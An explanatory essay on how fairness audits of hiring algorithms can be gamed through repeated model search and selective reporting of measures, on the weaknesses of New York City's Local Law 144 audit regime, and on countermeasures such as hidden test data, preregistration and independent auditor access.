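When training a model, the software may shuffle the data or start from random settings, so the same process can produce two equally accurate models that select different people. A team can therefore train many models and keep the one with the smallest gap between groups.

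Suppose a team accepts a gap in selection rates of up to 10 percentage points. It trains 20 models, each of which would select 50 per cent of all future applicants from group A and 35 per cent from group B. Every model has a true gap of 15 points and ought to fail. If the test set has 200 people from each group, the typical error in the measured gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{200} + \frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{200}} \approx 0.049$$

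or about 5 points. A model passes if luck makes its gap look at least 5 points smaller than it is, which happens about 15 per cent of the time. If the errors of the 20 models are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.15)^{20} \approx 0.96$$

On average, the lowest of 20 such results is 1.87 typical errors below the true value. The winner's measured gap would therefore be about 6 points, while its true gap would still be 15.

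If the team tests every model on the same 400 people, the errors are less independent, because similar models make similar decisions about those people. If the models shared three-quarters of the variation in their results, the best-scoring model's measured gap would average about 10.5 points. The team would still find a passing model a little under half the time, three times as often as if it had trained only one.

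Searching can also find a fairer model, since real models differ in their true gaps. If the true gaps vary around 15 points with a standard deviation of 3, and the errors are again independent, the winner has a true gap of about 12 points on average and a measured gap of about 4. The team would then report a gap that is, on average, about 8 points too small.

Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, used mortgage data from Boston to demonstrate the problem. They used the Fairlearn toolkit to train four types of model to have a small gap in selection rates between men and women, and repeated this for ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. One type, logistic regression, had an average gap of 20.1 per cent, about twice that of the others. On its best division, the gap was 6.7 per cent, the smallest of the four. A company that reported only the result from that division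 could present the least fair type of model as the fairest. In a second experiment, the gap for logistic regression was 8.7 per cent in one part of Boston and 30.6 per cent in another, so the choice of test area could be just as misleading.

### When the search is worthwhile

US discrimination law gives companies a reason to search for less discriminatory models, because they may be liable if they refuse an equally effective alternative that would cause a smaller gap between groups. Critics have objected that this search could go on forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a rule for stopping. A company keeps training models as long as the expected reduction in the true gap is worth more than the cost of another model. The company cannot observe the true gap, so it uses the measured gaps to calculate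 an upper limit on the likely gain from one more model. In tests on credit and housing data, the gain per extra model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than 10.

The data must be new to the model, however. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, prove that if no two applicants are identical, some decision rule will be perfectly accurate on one existing data set and show no gap on another. The rule could accept everyone with a good outcome in the first data set and everyone in the second, but it would be useless for new applicants. No court would accept such a rule, but Laufer and colleagues point out that no clear line separates it from an ordinary model that fits its data too closely. They conclude that numbers alone can't establish that one model is a less discriminatory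 alternative to another, and that courts also need to ask whether the alternative is reasonable, for instance whether it is much more complicated than the original. In their own experiments, some reductions in the gap held up on new data, sometimes without reducing accuracy.

### Judging past decisions and aiming for a target

Courts compare selection rates to judge past decisions, but Raghavan and Kim see more problems when developers use the comparison as a target. They describe a common routine in which the developer tests the model, removes the inputs that contribute most to any gap, rebuilds the model and repeats these steps until it passes. The developer may sincerely want to prevent discrimination, but the routine also makes it harder for a rejected applicant to bring a case.

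Psychologists who design employment tests have long checked selection rates before using a test. They weigh those rates against other evidence, such as how well the test predicts performance at work. When software automatically enforces a minimum impact ratio, nobody makes that judgement, and the developer may learn little about the models the software rejected.

Passing can also have little to do with the model. A system that selected people at random would pass, given a large enough sample, and so would many systems tested on carefully chosen data. The hiring system from earlier sections selects 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 200 of 1,000 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.40. Suppose the team adds 700 qualified applicants from group B to the test set. The system selects 490 of them, its usual rate of 70 per cent, which raises B's selection rate to 690/1,700, or 41 per cent, and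 the ratio to 0.81. The system now passes, although it will treat real applicants as it did before.

A team can also pick a cut-off at which the two groups' selection rates are similar, even though the scores favour one group. This hides the other group's disadvantage if recruiters then work down the list from the highest score.

Unlike courts, developers know the outcomes in their training data. An employer never learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job. Raghavan and Kim therefore recommend keeping the comparison of selection rates but also checking, before release, how accurately the model predicts overall and for each group, and whether its scores are calibrated within groups. Companies should also document and disclose their choices, including the pool of candidates, the cut-offs and the measures. Passing an audit should not protect a company from later legal challenges,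 because such protection would give it a stronger reason to manipulate the audit.

### Measures that nobody reports

A team that tests one model can still choose which measures to report. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes companies calculating many fairness measures and publishing only the favourable ones, or adding and removing characteristics until a measure looks good. If a report on the hiring system gave only equal opportunity and predictive parity, it would accurately show no gap but would be very misleading.

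Software toolkits can encourage a milder version of this. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that coding the ratio into popular toolkits has increased the potential for harm because the legal detail around it is lost. A toolkit can calculate a ratio in seconds from a column of decisions and a column of groups, but it cannot determine whether the employer recorded performance fairly or should be scoring applicants at all. A developer with a deadline may run only the checks the toolkit offers and treat the work as finished.

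Still, a checklist is better than nothing. Most of the practitioners Boufaied and colleagues interviewed used no explicit fairness measures, and they might have found some gaps by running a standard set. But a checklist does harm when a team uses it as a reason to stop investigating.

### New York's audit law

New York City shows most clearly what happens when a law requires a test but not a particular result. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants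 who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Enforcement began in July 2023.

The law has no pass mark. The city tells employers in its guidance that they need not take any specific action in response to an audit's results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

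Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, it applies if the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. If an employer weights the software's score at 40 per cent and an interview and a CV at 30 per cent each, the law applies. If another employer weights the same software's score and an interview at 50 per cent each, the software may have more influence, but the employer can argue that the law does not apply because neither factor outweighs the other.

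In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required audits and notices to applicants, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer without an audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool was exempt, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell whether the employer is complying. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other parts of the job market.

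### Why the published results looked good

Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

An employer with a poor audit result has good reason not to publish it. Wright and colleagues calculate a maximum fine of $547,500 a year for not complying, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant bring a much more expensive case. The researchers could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but one employer had removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the study began.

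*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examines a later and larger collection of 116 audits published by November 2024, of which 53 per cent had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is more compatible with the earlier finding than it seems, because a full audit contains 23 ratios. If 2.3 per cent of ratios are low, as in the first study, and the low ratios are spread at random, about four in ten full audits will contain at least one. The later figure also shows that some employers do publish unfavourable results.

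Missing data makes even the favourable ratios uncertain. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest possible selection rate for each group, assuming that everyone with missing data belonged to it:

$$\frac{s}{n+x} \leq \text{selection rate} \leq \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Here $n$ is the group's known number of applicants, $s$ the number selected and $x$ the number of applicants with missing data. Suppose a tool selects 450 of 1,000 applicants from group B and half of group A, so the reported ratio is 0.90. If another 500 applicants did not state their group, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27. By this method, 70 per cent of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that it is extreme to assume all the applicants with missing data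 belong to one group. When they instead assumed that these applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the others, 28 per cent could still be below 0.8.

### How the city enforced it

To enforce the law, the city relies mainly on complaints, but applicants may not know that software assessed them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits.

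The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. These changes may help it catch more missing or defective audits, but they would not set a pass mark or change which employers the law covers.

### When the auditor tests something else

An accurate audit can still describe a different system from the one applicants face. New York allows an auditor to combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer using the tool for the first time can rely on an audit that contains none of its own data, even if that employer sets a much higher cut-off than the others.

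If there is too little real data, the auditor can use "test data" from another source, and the city has set no standards for it. About 16 per cent of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected relied on test data. In some of them, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random. Random scores tend to be similar for every group, so the result shows nothing about the tool. One published dashboard based entirely on test data rated results green, yellow or red, and rated all of them green.

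A company could also mislead an auditor deliberately. An auditor who sends test cases to a system and reads the answers usually cannot tell whether real applicants get the same version with the same settings. Black and colleagues cite earlier work on models whose explanations look fair even though their decisions are not. They found little research on companies deliberately choosing models that pass fairness tests but treat people unfairly in use, so nobody knows how common this is.

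The auditor's independence also matters. New York's rules exclude auditors who helped develop or use the tool, or who work for or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But the company being audited can still choose and pay the auditor. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* points out that an auditor who depends on such fees has a reason to keep clients happy. It compares the pymetrics audit, in which academics examined code and data, with a commercial firm's audit of another hiring company, HireVue. The commercial firm read the documents for one assessment and interviewed people, but did not independently analyse the data or test the models. HireVue then misrepresented the audit in a press release. Two cases cannot show that commercial auditors are generally less thorough, but both companies could call their tools "audited".

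Financial auditors also take fees from the companies they examine. Unlike auditors of algorithms, they have to follow detailed professional standards and can be liable if they help conceal fraud. Investors notice when a company with clean accounts collapses. Discrimination by software is harder to see, because each rejected applicant knows about only one decision.

### Whether an audit can certify a bad policy

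A more basic objection applies even to honest audits. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit may certify an unequal policy if it starts after an institution has chosen the system's objective. They call this risk "bias laundering", because someone makes a political choice about what to predict, developers turn it into a technical target, and the public then sees it with an auditor's approval. For example, the hospital algorithm that predicted the cost of care could have passed an audit of how accurately it predicted cost.

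Ragnedda and Ruiu therefore want every important audit to establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits from it, who is harmed by its errors, and who can challenge a decision. People affected by the system should be able to influence its objective before anyone uses it, as Amsterdam's Participation Council tried to do.

Defenders of narrow tests can reply that a modest rule protects people better than an ambitious one if officials enforce only the modest one. An inspector can check an impact ratio from four numbers. Deciding what counts as a failing answer to "who controls the system?" is much harder, and a company could respond with pages of reassuring text. Raghavan and Kim add that comparing selection rates can reveal a problem that biased records would hide. If past managers gave women unfairly low ratings, a model that copies those ratings may look accurate,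 but the gap in selection rates will still be visible.

New York's experience partly supports both sides. The city missed most of the possible violations even though the law mainly requires simple arithmetic and publication, so it would probably have struggled with a broader test. But the law is a poor example of a narrow, enforceable test, because it has no pass mark and lets employers decide whether they are covered.

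The two approaches can also be used at different times. Before development starts, people outside the project team can review the objective and the proposed measure of success, with the power to reject them. Narrow tests can then check each version of the system. This would not resolve every political disagreement, but it would prevent people from treating a passed test as a substitute for an open decision about the objective and how to measure it.

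### Which countermeasures help

The most direct remedy for a lucky winner is to test it again on fresh data that the developers have never seen. In the example with 20 models, the winner's chance of passing a second test of the same size falls back to 15 per cent if its true gap is 15 points. The protection weakens each time the team tries again:

| Models tried on hidden data, each with a true gap of 15 points | Chance that at least one passes |
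|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 20 | 96% |

These figures assume independent errors, as before. Whoever holds the data should limit the number of attempts and report how many the team made. A larger test set also helps. With 2,000 people from each group instead of 200, the chance that any of the 20 models passes is about 1 per cent.

Hidden test data is expensive, and a regulator can't use the same set for every company. As Raghavan and Kim point out, a tool that scores video interviews needs videos, while a tool that scores questionnaires needs answers to those particular questions. The data must also be similar to what future applicants will submit, and keeping it secret does not ensure that.

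Requiring several measures makes a bad model less likely to pass by luck. If it has a 15 per cent chance of passing each of three independent tests, its chance of passing all three is about 0.3 per cent, and the chance that at least one of 20 such models passes all three is about 7 per cent. In practice the tests use the same people and their results overlap, so the protection is weaker. It must also be possible to satisfy all the measures at once when base rates differ. Above all, the team has to name the measures before it sees the results, because otherwise each extra measure is another chance to find a favourable number.

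Black and colleagues recommend registering tests in advance and documenting every analysis. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) propose multiverse analysis, in which a team repeats the evaluation under many reasonable combinations of choices. A company could publish the same single pass whether its model passes in 95 of 100 combinations or only 8, but reporting the results for all 100 lets readers see the difference.

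Independent access is the best protection against an audit of the wrong system. Brookings recommends that auditors have unrestricted access to some combination of data, code and models, examine a representative sample of models and be paid before they deliver their results. It also advises them not to assume good faith. If the company keeps every version of the system it has used and the decisions each version made, the auditor can run a sample of real applications through the stored version and check that the decisions match. This works only if the company's records are complete, so the auditor also needs a way to verify them, such as asking a sample of applicants what decision they received.

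Publishing failures would show which tools do badly and make it harder to advertise one pass out of many attempts. One auditor labelled results as passes, and Gerchick and colleagues could not find any published audit in which it had reported a failure. They recommend that employers submit every audit to a public register and keep old versions available, since some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address.

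A register would not help if employers could still avoid it by deciding that the law did not cover them. A stronger rule would require every large employer to declare whether it uses software to screen applicants, and how. Employers could still lie, but the city could inspect a random sample of those that answered "no".
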